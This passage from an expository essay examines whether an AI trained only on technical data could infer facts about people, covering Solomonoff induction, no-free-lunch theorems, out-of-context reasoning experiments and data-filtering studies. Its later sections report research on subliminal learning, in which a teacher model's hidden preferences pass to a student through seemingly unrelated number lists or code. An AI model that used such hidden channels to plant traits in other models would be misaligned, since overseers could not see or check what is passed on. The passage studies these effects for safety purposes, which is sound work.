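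Yudkowsky concedes that evidence sets a limit. On average, one more bit can eliminate at most half of the remaining probability. Suppose each surviving hypothesis predicts the next digit with certainty, and those that predict a 1 have a total probability of p. The digit is 1 with probability p, which eliminates a share of 1 − p. It is 0 with probability 1 − p, which eliminates a share of p. The average share eliminated is therefore

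2p(1 − p).

This average is highest, at 50%, when p is 50%. If p is 90%, the average is 18%, so the reasoner learns little from a digit it could mostly predict. Yudkowsky also accepts that redundant bits add no information, and that a bit carries no information about anything it is uncorrelated with.

The limit still allows a reasoner to infer a lot from little data, since twenty evenly balanced bits can reduce a million hypotheses to about one. To reach the limit, a reasoner with infinite computing power would simulate all universes with simple physics and look for Earths where the stars flicker in the observed order. It would weight these universes by simplicity, as Solomonoff induction does. Yudkowsky would bet that no superintelligence will ever come close to the limit, though not at very extreme odds.

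### Three frames of a falling apple

Part of the claim about general relativity is trivial for an ideal reasoner. Solomonoff induction starts with every computable theory, so it gives a computable version of general relativity some probability before any data arrive. It is harder to determine how much three frames would raise that probability.

titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, argued in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023) that they would not help. titotal accepts that the first few frames are very informative. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, patches near its centre move farther across the picture than patches near its edge, which suggests a solid object in three dimensions. A third frame can reveal that its speed is changing. But later frames mostly repeat what earlier ones showed. After 20 frames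 of steady acceleration, the 21st adds very little. More pixels don't necessarily help either, since a 400-megapixel camera with its lens cap on records no more than a Game Boy camera would.

Newton's law of gravity is hard to see in a video of falling apples. It implies that all masses attract each other, but two falling apples do not visibly approach each other. If they weigh 0.1 kilograms each and are half a metre apart, the pull between them is about 2 × 10⁻¹² newtons, billions of times weaker than the push of a gentle breeze. titotal calculates that this pull would move them about a tenth of a nanometre in ten seconds, but forgot to divide the force by the mass of an apple. The correct distance is about 1.3 nanometres, or about a millionth of a pixel if each pixel covers a millimetre.

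Other explanations of the fall are simpler than Newton's. The camera could be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground could pull everything down with the same acceleration. Newton's explanation needs an object outside the picture that is about 10²⁵ times as massive as anything in it. The evidence that favoured Einstein's theory over Newton's is even harder to obtain. Part of it was a drift in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century, which astronomers found after a very long period of telescope observations.

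titotal also included a picture of an apple and one of some grass, and invited readers to work out how a superintelligence could derive general relativity from them. At the end, titotal revealed that both were computer-made, with software that contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. This is a good demonstration that a convincing picture of an apple doesn't require any particular law of gravity. A reasoner might still infer that someone outside the simulation knew what apples look like, but it would have little evidence about the laws of that outside world.

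Defenders of the claim reply that the fundamental laws would fit in less than a kilobyte, while an image holds megabytes. Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, gives a larger estimate. He puts a program for the known laws at about 20,000 bytes and guesses that the shortest version might be a tenth of that, or 2,000 bytes (16,000 bits). An uncompressed picture of 1280 by 720 pixels holds about 22 million bits, so it has plenty of room for evidence about the laws.

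Whether the data contain that evidence depends on what the bits describe. Suppose a hypothesis that things accelerate downwards, and nothing more, takes 1,000 bits, while one that includes all of known physics and a planet below the frame takes 20,000. Both must also describe the exact colours of the apple, the background and the random noise in the camera. If that takes 10 million bits under either hypothesis, those bits cancel out, and the simpler hypothesis remains favoured by 2¹⁹⁰⁰⁰ to 1.

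But full physics might shorten the description of the scene, because it explains why the sky is blue and how drops of water on the apple bend light. To offset its extra length, it would need to save 19,000 bits, or 0.2% of the 10 million, and nobody knows whether it would. To make these savings, the hypothesis must also specify how the laws lead to this planet, this apple and this camera, which some participants in the debate thought would take far more bits than the laws themselves.

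There would still be no direct evidence for general relativity, because its effects are much too small to show where it differs from Newton's gravity. An ideal reasoner might conceivably reach it indirectly, by first working out how light behaves and then noticing that Newton's gravity does not fit with that behaviour, but neither Yudkowsky nor his defenders have shown that three frames are enough.

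Most of titotal's objections are much weaker if the reasoner has technical data instead of a webcam. According to titotal, scientists discovered the laws of physics by isolating one variable at a time with specialised equipment. Henry Cavendish, for instance, measured the gravitational pull between balls using a 160-kilogram ball and a delicate balance shielded from the wind. A physics data set contains the results of such experiments, as well as tables of Mercury's orbit. An ideal reasoner could therefore probably find the laws from far less data than physicists needed.

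### Why the whole can be simpler than its parts

An experiment anywhere provides evidence about the law of gravity because the law applies to every falling object, but only traces of the particular history that produced the English word for water provide evidence about that word.

*Does the universe in fact contain almost no information?* (Tegmark, 1996) explains how such a complicated world could come from a simple beginning. According to quantum mechanics, the early universe could not be perfectly uniform and was in a superposition, a combination of many slightly different states. Chaotic processes then amplified the differences, until Earth formed in one place in some branches of the superposition and a metre farther north in others. If the equations of quantum mechanics always hold, all these branches exist. Observers see only their own branch because large objects constantly interact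 with their surroundings, a process called decoherence.

A short program could specify the laws and the initial state, and therefore all the branches together. Specifying a single branch takes far more information. In Tegmark's example, a physicist measures the spins of silver atoms, each equally likely to be up or down, and records each spin as a 1 or a 0. Four atoms have 16 possible sequences of results, so specifying the one she sees takes four bits. With a million atoms it takes a million bits, but a very short program can print every possible sequence.

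In *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, Schmidhuber describes a program that runs every computable universe by switching among them. Such a program can be short, but finding our universe in its output may take a great deal of information.

Hutter gives an extreme case, the string formed by writing the whole numbers in binary one after another: 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on. It contains every finite sequence of binary digits, including a complete digital record of our universe if that record is finite. But finding the record requires knowing its position in the list, and that position, written in binary, is the record itself. For example, the sequence 1011 is the eleventh entry, and eleven in binary is 1011. Hutter calls such a theory "a theory of nothing" unless it comes with the observer's location.

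Tegmark's argument fails if measurement makes all but one of the outcomes disappear, as some interpretations of quantum mechanics hold. Each of Angélica's measurements would then add one bit to the universe as a whole. In *Is the Universe Really So Simple?* (2001), Ćirković raises several other objections, including the possibility that black holes destroy information. He also argues that the information physics deals with is what observers find in their own branch. This is clearly right for learning about people, because Angélica's notebook contains a million bits that nobody could derive from the laws, whether or not other Angélicas exist with different notebooks.

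### How many bits does it take to find Earth?

The bits that pick out our planet and its history from all those the laws allow are *location bits*. Hutter calculates how many it would take to find the Sun by listing all stars in the order they formed. He estimates that there are about 10¹¹ galaxies with 10¹¹ stars each, and triples this to include stars that have died. The Sun's place in the list then takes

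log₂ (3 × 10²²) ≈ 75 bits.

Picking Earth from the eight planets takes three more bits, and picking one person from seven billion takes another 33, for a total of 111.

If no other location bits were needed, Yudkowsky's idea would work very well for humanity. An ideal reasoner would need perhaps 16,000 bits for the laws, a little more for a simple initial state, and 78 bits to find Earth. A few kilobytes of suitable physics data might determine all these bits. The reasoner could then run the program and read every book ever written, even though its training data contained no human language.

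But Hutter's index points to a star in a history the program has already computed. He lists random noise as a separate part of a complete theory and leaves it out of this calculation. In a universe with quantum chance, many histories are possible, and the reasoner also has to find the right one.

Yudkowsky made this point himself in *Complexity and Intelligence*, a few months after the story. He guesses that the whole universe, with all its quantum branches, might take only 500 bits to describe. Finding Earth among the branches would take about as many bits as listing the positions of all its atoms. Earth has about 10⁵⁰ atoms, so this is far more information than any data set could hold. He adds that looking at the stars mainly helps someone learn where they are in the universe.

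Most of those bits, such as those specifying the position of each grain of sand, don't matter for understanding people. The relevant ones record the accidents that shaped human bodies, minds and societies. Some of these accidents probably depended on quantum chance. A particle of radiation can cause a mutation, for example, and chaotic weather can amplify tiny disturbances until they determine whether a ship sinks. The 12.5 million bits for an adult's English are one estimate of how much information such accidents have produced, although some of those bits may be predictable from the laws.

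### A million accidents

Suppose a million independent accidents of this kind shaped humanity, each with two equally likely outcomes. Specifying the whole history then takes a million bits. If a set of technical data reveals how 1,000 of them turned out, such as whether people count in tens, 999,000 bits remain unknown, which leaves 2⁹⁹⁹⁰⁰⁰ possible histories.

The ideal reasoner can simulate all the candidate worlds, but they all produce the same data, like the two worlds with identical stripped code and physics tables, so each accident that the data did not reveal is still equally likely to have gone either way.

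Correlations would help the reasoner guess more facts, but they would not make the data more informative overall. Suppose that each of the 1,000 known accidents also predicts ten others with 90% accuracy. The reasoner can now make good guesses about 10,000 more facts, which could be very useful. However, the correlations also mean that describing the whole history takes only about 994,690 bits before the reasoner sees the data. The data remove 1,000 of these, as before, and leave about 993,690.

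In the extreme case, the million accidents would fall into 1,000 groups, and the outcome of any one accident would determine the rest of its group. Data that revealed one accident from each group would reveal everything, but only because the whole history contained just 1,000 bits. Human vocabulary is not like this, since someone who knows the English word for water can't work out the word for stone.

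This kind of search has a great advantage over ordinary code analysis because the ideal reasoner can generate its own reference data by examining the people in the simulated histories that produce a given pattern. For example, if the order of the keys on a keyboard depends partly on which letters often occur together in English, the histories that reproduce this order will more often contain languages with similar spelling patterns. The reasoner would notice this without having seen a labelled sample of English. However, the layout can provide at most its 88 bits of information about the language.

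The reasoner could also learn what is typical of species that do physics. If nearly all such species in its simulations live in groups, trade and teach their young, it could be confident that we do too. It would infer this from the laws of nature, so it would need hardly any bits to locate us. How much it could learn this way depends on how often evolution produces similar minds, which nobody knows.

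Readers of *That Alien Message* disagreed in the comments about whether an AI could infer human psychology from a video of a falling rock. Nick doubted it, because many alien species could have filmed the same rock. Marcello listed facts the video might reveal, including the strength of gravity, the density of the air and that our cameras record three colours, and thought an AI could learn a lot about our psychology from them. Nick replied that such facts rule out some psychologies but leave a wide range possible, unless evolution converges very strongly.

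Nick's position is stronger for anything specific to us. Marcello's facts concern our planet and our senses, and many different minds could develop on the same planet with the same kind of eyes. An ideal reasoner with a lot of technical data could probably form a fair picture of our environment and bodies, and a rough one of how technological species tend to behave. It could not derive a human language or the details of our institutions unless the data contained enough traces of them.

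The humans in Yudkowsky's story don't learn the aliens' psychology from physics alone either. For thousands of years they receive pictures of the aliens moving objects with their tentacles and making signs to teach the word for "rock". They then exchange messages with the aliens, and later persuade them to give humans access to the alien internet. A system trained only on technical data would have no such pictures and could not exchange messages with anyone.

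## Do no-free-lunch theorems limit inference in a structured world?

Technical data are consistent with many human histories, so an ideal inferrer's beliefs about people depend partly on its prior. *No-free-lunch theorems* seem to imply that no prior is better than any other. According to the best-known one, all learning methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. If every possible problem were equally likely in our world, an ideal inferrer could not use technical data to learn about people or anything else outside the data.

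### Four labellings of two unseen cases

David Wolpert published the theorem in 1996 for supervised learning, in which a learner sees some cases with their correct labels and has to label new ones. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain it with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl can be hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. Suppose someone has tried six kinds and disliked them all. The other two kinds are both hot and bright, but only one of them smells. There are four possible answers:

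| Which of the two kinds are tasty? | Errors if the learner predicts "neither" | Errors if the learner predicts "both" |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 2 |
| Only the smelly one | 1 | 1 |
| Only the odourless one | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

The learner could also predict that only the smelly kind is tasty, or only the odourless kind. Either prediction would again be completely right for one answer, half right for two and completely wrong for one. No other predictions are possible, so every learner gets half of the unseen cases wrong on average. This would still be true if the first six bowls had been delicious.

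Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, give a short general proof of the no-free-lunch result. If all labellings are equally likely, the labels a learner has seen do not change the probabilities of the labels it has not seen. With C possible labels, any guess about a new case is wrong with probability (C − 1)/C. They point out that, on this assumption, a green sky tomorrow would be as likely as a blue one even after a thousand years of blue skies.

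Early critics objected that the theorem assumes a random universe, where learning is impossible. Wolpert agreed that some methods work better than others in practice, but argued that nobody had formally justified any other assumption. He also averaged over all possible priors, and found that for any two methods, each beats the other under equally many priors. Sterkenburg and Grünwald seem right to reply that this only moves the uniform assumption from problems to priors, where it needs just as much justification. Wolpert later emphasised, in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), that how well a method generalises depends on how closely it matches the real distribution of problems.

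### A bad problem for every learner

Another no-free-lunch theorem, which doesn't use an average, states that for every learner there is some problem on which it does badly and another learner does well. The textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) gives a version with numbers. If a learner sees at most half of the possible cases, there is a yes-or-no problem on which it has at least a one in ten chance of getting at least a tenth of cases wrong, even though a perfect rule exists. In the oatmeal example, the learner that predicts "neither" fails if both kinds are tasty, while the one that predicts "both" succeeds. Putnam's proof that every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence is the same type of result.

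This theorem holds in any world, however orderly, but it doesn't show that anyone will ever face the bad problem. It matters here for an ideal inferrer only if inferring facts about people is among the problems that its prior handles badly.

### Real data are compressible

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) argue that Wolpert's average is irrelevant in practice because nearly all of the data sets in it are patternless. The probability that a program can shorten a random string by k bits or more is at most 2¹⁻ᵏ, which is about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰ for 100 bits. Real data have patterns that make them compressible. A collection of Amazon reviews compressed to 393 megabytes, compared with 837 megabytes after random shuffling. A collection of recorded speech compressed to 8.4 gigabytes, compared with 9.7 gigabytes after shuffling.

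They also proved a no-free-lunch theorem of their own, which links learning directly to compression. If a classifier gives the correct label a probability of p, an efficient code can store that label in about log₂ (1/p) bits. A file of labels is therefore compressible if a short program can predict them well. Random labels are almost never compressible, so no short program can predict them. More exactly, for n random labels from C classes, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that every classifier p needs an average of at least

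log₂ C − (K(p) + 2 log₂ K(p) + log₂ (1/δ) + c) / n

bits per label, where c is a constant. Take a million random yes-or-no labels and a classifier that takes 10,000 bits to describe. Ignoring c, the classifier will almost certainly need at least 0.99 bits per label, when pure guessing needs 1. This limits its accuracy to about 56%, even on the labels it trained on.

A much larger classifier can memorise the labels, but its description is then about as long as the list. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, recount a well-known experiment in which image networks memorised randomly assigned labels almost perfectly but were useless on new pictures.

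To show that real labels differ from random ones, Goldblum and colleagues trained small networks on several tables of data, after balancing the classes so that a network could not succeed by always choosing the most common class. They added up the bits needed to store the compressed network, the labels given its predictions, and the code that runs it (about 2.5 kilobytes). For most tables, the total was well below the log₂ C bits per label that random labels from C classes would need. Two standard collections of small photographs gave similar results.

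### Image networks on tables, and untrained language models

Goldblum and colleagues next took networks designed for images and tested them on tables of data about subjects such as airline delays and link clicks. These networks detect patterns among neighbouring pixels. The researchers turned each row of a table into a picture by giving every column its own pixel, so neighbouring pixels had no special connection. The networks still predicted the labels well.

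A theorem helps to explain why. If a trained network takes K bits to describe, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error rate on new cases exceeds its error rate on n training examples by at most

√((K ln 2 + ln (1/δ)) / 2n).

With K = 10,000, n = 100,000 and 99% confidence, the gap is at most 19 percentage points. Bounds of this kind accounted for most of the networks' success in the experiments. A network built for one subject can therefore do well on another if a fairly simple rule fits the data.

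The researchers also tested whether language models favour simple sequences. The sequence 0, 3, 8, 15, for example, has a short formula, (2 + i) × i, where i counts up from zero. OpenAI's GPT-3 gave exponentially lower probabilities to sequences that needed longer formulas. But GPT-3 could have learned this preference from the huge amount of human text it was trained on, so the researchers also tested untrained copies of GPT-2 with random weights. These copies generated strings of two symbols, and the researchers measured each string's complexity by the length of the shortest block that produces it when repeated.

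Even the untrained models had a slight bias towards simple strings. For strings of 100 symbols, average complexity was about 98.0, compared with 98.4 for coin tosses and between 46 and 61 for trained GPT-2 models. With 100,000 strings per model, the small effect in untrained models is statistically secure, but nearly all of the trained models' bias came from training. A system trained only on technical data would presumably acquire its biases from those data instead.

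### Is simplicity the right preference?

Later work has challenged the idea that one preference for simplicity suits every problem. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested networks on 16 tables of real data, where standard networks usually did worse than decision trees. They closed the gap by changing the activation function, which determines how each artificial neuron responds to its input, so that the networks could learn more abrupt rules. The change hardly helped on image classification. The earlier success of image networks on tables therefore shows that a preference for simplicity is useful for tables, but not that it is the best preference available.

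*Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) treats uniform data as unrealistic and derives a no-free-lunch theorem for uneven data. The number of examples sufficient for learning grows roughly exponentially with the data's Rényi entropy, a measure related to Shannon entropy. At 20 bits, on the order of a million examples are enough, even if there are vastly more possible cases.

Sterkenburg and colleagues raise the more basic objection that whether a single rule counts as simple depends on the language used to describe it. They know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of individual rules to accuracy without further assumptions. The limit used for the image networks holds for any prior fixed in advance, but it is tight only when the rules that fit the data happen to be short under that prior, which depends on the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss several ways to connect simplicity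 to accuracy. One is that the world is simple, and a more modest one is that people collect and organise data in ways that leave simple patterns in them. The modest proposal is more plausible, but it would mean that some of the order in technical data comes from the people who made them.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* also asks why anyone should prefer simple rules. Suppose an unknown rule for the numbers 0 to 18 turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. Most people would expect it to turn 0 into 0. But the rule

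x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11),

keeping only the remainder after division by 19, fits the same three examples and turns 0 into 9. It is tempting to answer that simple rules have worked before. The paper proves that this is no help, because a list of past problems is itself a data set, and a uniform average over all possible lists leaves the next problem completely open.

Its own solution is to prefer programs that are short for a computer with access to everything the reasoner already knows. Another predictor can then outperform the reasoner by at most a constant plus the number of bits of information about the data that its program contains and the reasoner lacks. For example, a built-in Turkish dictionary would give it an advantage in predicting Turkish text over a reasoner that doesn't know Turkish.

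### Which sound names which object?

A preference for simplicity helps in inferring regularities, but many facts about people are arbitrary. Suppose a language has two words, "bim" and "dok", one meaning water and the other stone. A program in which "bim" means water is about as long as one in which it means stone. Solomonoff's prior therefore gives the two pairings roughly equal probability, and data that fit both equally well cannot change this.

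Lattimore and Hutter mention that no-free-lunch results hold even for some non-uniform priors, because those priors are symmetrical across certain problems. Solomonoff's prior is not symmetrical overall, and they prove that a learner can beat chance on average under it, though they call this result "extremely weak". But the prior is nearly symmetrical between "bim" and "dok", so Wolpert's conclusion roughly holds for this question even in a world with simple laws.

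The same problem arises for a full vocabulary. Matching 40,000 words with 40,000 ready-made concepts takes about 554,000 bits, and hardly any of the possible matchings have a much shorter description. The exceptions are orderly, such as a language whose words, in alphabetical order, name objects of increasing size. A simplicity prior gives each of these languages a higher probability than English, so to that extent it favors the wrong ones.

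Birthdays are another example. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, treat them as facts with no pattern to learn. Their analysis implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a language model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its initial training. *Innovation* (2026) finds that more text does not remove the problem. Under its assumptions, any model that goes beyond the facts it has seen produces falsehoods at a comparable rate. An ideal inferrer could avoid false statements by giving every date an appropriate probability, but it would still lack the 8.5 bits needed to specify a birthday.

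The simplest explanation of people's behaviour may not reveal what they want, either. Someone who loses at chess may have tried to win and played badly, or tried to lose and played well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that observing behaviour is not enough to separate a person's goals from their way of planning. A reasonable preference for simple explanations does not solve this, because it cannot distinguish the true explanation from some badly wrong ones. The reasoner also needs assumptions about what counts as a mistake, which observations alone cannot supply.

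A simplicity prior can fail even on a very simple rule if the data are unrepresentative. Lattimore and Hutter consider the 16 strings of four binary digits, each labelled with its own first digit. If a learner sees only the eight strings from 0000 to 0111, the simplest rule that fits is that every label is 0, which is wrong for all eight remaining strings. A random half of the strings would probably have revealed the true rule. Technical data are not a random sample of facts about the world, so an ideal inferrer that extended their patterns to people might make similar mistakes.

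### When one clue settles several facts

Unlike arbitrary facts such as names, many facts about humans depend on one another or on physical constraints, so one clue can settle several. The spacing of keys on a keyboard suggests the width of a finger, and hence the rough size of a hand and a body. Given the planet's gravity and the chemistry of food, an ideal inferrer could then estimate how much people eat, how much they can lift and how far they can walk in a day. From there, it might infer that they need farms, transport and some way to share out what they produce. Grammatical features are linked too. For example, languages that put the object before the verb tend to use postpositions.

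The inferrer could find such links by simulation if they follow from physics or are common among evolved species. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* suggests that, with unlimited computing power, even Plato might have discovered the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. But it says that trends in art, culture and politics are unpredictable even in principle, and it leaves open how much of the transformer's design is historical accident.

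Names are not completely arbitrary either. Common words tend to be short, and words for "mother" in many unrelated languages resemble "mama", probably because babies find those sounds easy. But patterns like these leave most of a vocabulary open. Suppose an outsider has lists of all 40,000 words and concepts and knows how often people mention each concept. Suppose too that a word's length reveals perfectly which of four equal classes, from rare to common, it belongs to. The outsider then only has to match 10,000 words with 10,000 concepts in each class, which takes

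4 × log₂ 10,000! ≈ 474,000 bits.

Word length has saved 80,000 of the 554,000 bits, or 14%. Real word lengths are a much less reliable guide.

### What counts as a good prior

Wolpert's theorem does not rule out an ideal inferrer learning from technical data. The theorem averages over mostly patternless worlds, and a prior that favours short programs should do well on physical laws, file formats and whatever human facts follow from them. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) similarly attributes the success of seemingly universal networks to built-in preferences that match the structure of real data.

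The no-free-lunch theorems show that a prior has to supply whatever the data leave undecided. For physics, a preference for short programs may be enough. But to settle which sound means water in a human language, a prior would have to favour the actual answer over equally simple alternatives, so it would already contain information about people. Developers who gave a STEM AI such a prior would be giving it that information, even if they kept every human fact out of its training data.

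## Do trained AI models recover facts that were left out of their data?

A trained AI model has limited computing power, so it may miss facts that an ideal inferrer would find. Models have still inferred hidden facts from indirect evidence in several experiments. But those models had already learned a great deal from human text, so their success is weak evidence of what a system that has never seen any could infer.

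### What a limited learner can find

Epiplexity, the measure that Finzi and colleagues proposed for the structure such a learner can extract, has a precise definition. Suppose the learner may use any program P that predicts the data X within a time limit, and chooses the one with the smallest total of

|P| + E[log₂ (1/P(X))].

Here |P| is the program's length in bits, and the second term is the average number of bits needed to store the data with the help of its predictions. The length of the chosen program is the epiplexity, and the second term measures what still looks random. A million coin tosses have almost no epiplexity, because a very short program predicts them as well as anything can. The output of a strong random-number generator scores about the same, even though a short program and a short seed produced all of it. (The generator behind the NSA's elliptic-curve seeds was weak enough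 for Claude to run backwards.)

To estimate epiplexity, Finzi and colleagues train a neural network and track its loss, which is the average number of bits it would need to store the next piece of data. Suppose the loss falls steadily from 5 bits per character to 2 over the first million characters and then stays there. The area between the loss curve and its final level is a triangle of

½ × 3 × 1,000,000 = 1.5 million bits,

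which is roughly how much the network has learned. A stricter method typically gives an answer several times smaller.

In one experiment, researchers scrambled a row of 32 binary digits with four steps of a fixed rule. A network was given the original row without its first *h* digits and had to predict the scrambled row. It eventually did as well as possible, but the computing power it needed grew exponentially with *h*, as if it were trying all 2^h combinations of the missing digits. Ten missing digits have about 1,000 combinations, and 40 would have about a trillion. If each missing digit left its own separate trace, the network could determine them one at a time, and 40 digits would take only 80 checks, two for each digit. In technical data, a decimal comma is a separate trace of this kind. A keyboard layout is harder to decode because it reflects both a language's spelling and the history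 of typewriters.

What a model learns also depends on the order of its data. Finzi and colleagues trained some networks on chess games with the moves before the final position, and others with the final position first. Both versions contain the same information, so an ideal inferrer would learn the same amount from either. But the networks that saw the position first learned more structure and, after further training, were better at judging which side was ahead. A model that fails to find a fact in one arrangement of the data might therefore still find it in another.

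Among three data sets of the same size, web text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small photographs, in which more than 99% of the information looked random. Epiplexity measures the amount of structure in data, whatever its subject, so a high score for engineering data would not mean that the data reveal anything about people.

### A city identified by distances

The best-known test of whether models can infer a missing fact is *Connecting the Dots* (2024), by Johannes Treutlein, Dami Choi and colleagues. They replaced the names of Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos with random codes such as "City 50337", then fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on distances and compass directions between these places and known cities. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, and the researchers added noise to the distances so that the model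 could not match them to memorised figures.

They fine-tuned ten copies of GPT-3.5 on 25,225 examples each, or 5,045 per hidden city. When asked which city a code stood for, the copies named the right city 56% of the time on average. They could also use the answer in other questions. When asked what people commonly eat in the hidden city, with dishes from neighbouring countries as the alternatives, the copies gave the correct dish an average probability of 57%.

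As a control, the researchers usually asked the same question about a different code. A model that output "Paris" for every code would do no better on the real question than on the control, but the fine-tuned models consistently did better. The researchers also put up to 200 of the examples in the prompt instead of training on them. This essentially failed, which suggests that the models inferred the cities during training rather than when answering.

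Exact distances to three known cities are usually enough to locate a place on the globe, so the models used their evidence very inefficiently. They also needed facts that GPT-3.5 had already learned from human text, such as where Sydney is, that Paris is in France and what French people eat. If every city in the data had been replaced by a code, the distances would have revealed the cities' relative positions, up to a mirror image, but not which city was Paris. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model can decode indirect clues, but only when it already has reference data.

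Other tasks required less knowledge of the world. The models learned simple functions from pairs of inputs and outputs and could often write down the definition, even one as unusual as x + 883. In another task they saw tosses of biased coins. It takes at least 122 tosses to distinguish, with 90% confidence, a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that does so 80% of the time. The researchers could use the probabilities a model gave to identify the coin it had trained on for 22 of 24 copies of GPT-3.5 and all eight copies of GPT-4. GPT-4 did better on all four tasks that both models attempted, and both are now old, so their failures are poor evidence of what current models would miss.

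In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) repeated some of these tasks on the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, a newer model from Google. When they fine-tuned all of its layers, it learned to predict the distances or function outputs but could hardly ever identify the city or function. Fine-tuning a single layer worked well for a function and moderately well for cities.

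Wang and colleagues found that this single layer had mostly learned to add one fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activity. When they trained Gemma to choose safe options, the words most closely associated with the vector included "cautious", "lowering" and Chinese and Kannada words for reducing, though the tenth was the unrelated word "clarinet". They suggest that the original model already represents the concept and that fine-tuning only pushes the model towards it. If so, reference data would be essential. The evidence is weaker for cities and functions, where the vectors had no obvious meaning. The researchers might have expected each vector to match the difference between the model's activity for the real name and its activity for the code, but it did not.

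*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) similarly finds that models use facts from earlier training to interpret new training data. Evans (2026) warns in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* that researchers often aren't sure whether a model has reasoned its way to an answer or memorised it. Memorisation is unlikely to explain City 50337, since the code was random, but it could easily explain why a model that has read about people appears to deduce facts about them.

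### Traits that pass through numbers

Data with no visible connection to a subject can still influence what a model says about it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a teacher model to love a particular animal and had it continue lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a student model on the lists. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) recounts that the student sometimes picked up the preference, and might answer a question about its favourite animal with "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" Cloud and colleagues found the same effect when the teacher wrote code instead of number lists.

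*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises research on how this works. Instructing the teacher to love cats has nearly the same effect on it as adding a steering vector, and the student learns a similar vector from the numbers. Most of the transfer depends on the rare positions in a list where teachers with different favourite animals would write different numbers. This is expected because a number that every teacher would write carries no information about the favourite animal.

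Cloud and colleagues originally found that the teacher and student had to start as the same model. Their theoretical explanation was that when a student learns to copy a teacher that started with the same weights, its weights tend to move in the same direction as the teacher's did, even if the copied text is about something else. The strongest results still come from matched pairs. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen student trained on a million number lists from a Qwen teacher that favored cats named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers.

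Results for unmatched pairs are much weaker. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested three animals in both directions between Qwen and OLMo, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested a skill, counting letters. Its Qwen teacher had 97.6% accuracy, and a Qwen student improved by training on the teacher's answers to 11,000 ordinary requests. The control was a student that trained on answers from the original Qwen model to the same requests. It stayed at about 27%. The following figures are for students from a different family than their teacher:

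| Teacher and student | Trait or skill | Without the teacher's influence | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen to Llama | Names cats | 0% | A few percent |
| OLMo to Qwen | Names cats | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| OLMo to Qwen | Names dogs | 10.1% | 5.2% |
| OLMo to Qwen | Names tigers | 8.4% | 2.6% |
| Qwen to OLMo | Names cats | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Qwen to OLMo | Names dogs | 11.9% | 13.2% |
| Qwen to OLMo | Names tigers | 11.3% | 6.2% |
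| Qwen to Nemotron | Counts letters correctly | 9.3% | 9.5% |

The Llama result, from the experiment with a million lists, shows that some influence can cross between model families. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) varied one shared feature at a time. It concludes that the teacher and student need not share their initial weights, training text, size or architecture for influence to pass, though it may pass more easily in one direction than the other.

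Developers who used an ordinary chatbot to write mathematics problems for a STEM AI might therefore pass on some of the chatbot's traits, even after checking that every problem was purely mathematical. But the students in these experiments had already been trained on a great deal of text about cats. The number lists only had to make one familiar answer more likely, and choosing one animal from 50 takes fewer than six bits. If a student's training data had never included animals, there would be no such answer to make more likely. These results also do not suggest that human programmers would pass on their traits in this way, since people do not share a starting point with the model.

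### Models with a subject removed

Filtering experiments leave a subject out of the training data and test whether the model knows about it anyway. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for biology that might help someone make a weapon. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter discarded every document with at least two terms from a blocklist, which was 8.42% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase.

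The missing knowledge was hard to test for because always choosing the longest answer on a standard four-option quiz would score 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore also used a version with 1,076 questions in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version, and their other abilities did not noticeably suffer.

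These models did not reconstruct the missing biology from the rest of science. The filter deliberately erred on the side of removing too much, so the remaining documents may have lacked the necessary clues. Or the clues may have been there but too hard for the models to use. The quiz also tested immediate recall, so a model with time to reason might have done better.

In a further test, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt, which showed that they could understand the missing facts. They had plenty of reference data and lacked only the facts. A STEM AI would be in nearly the opposite position, with some evidence about people in its data but little that would help to interpret it.

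The filtered models were also slow to relearn the subject, resisting 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (roughly a gigabyte) of relevant text. An ideal inferrer would presumably need far less text. The researchers also added false biology documents to the training data, but this often raised the models' scores. They suspect that the documents helped the models exploit patterns in the questions, so a better score does not always mean that a model has recovered the missing knowledge.

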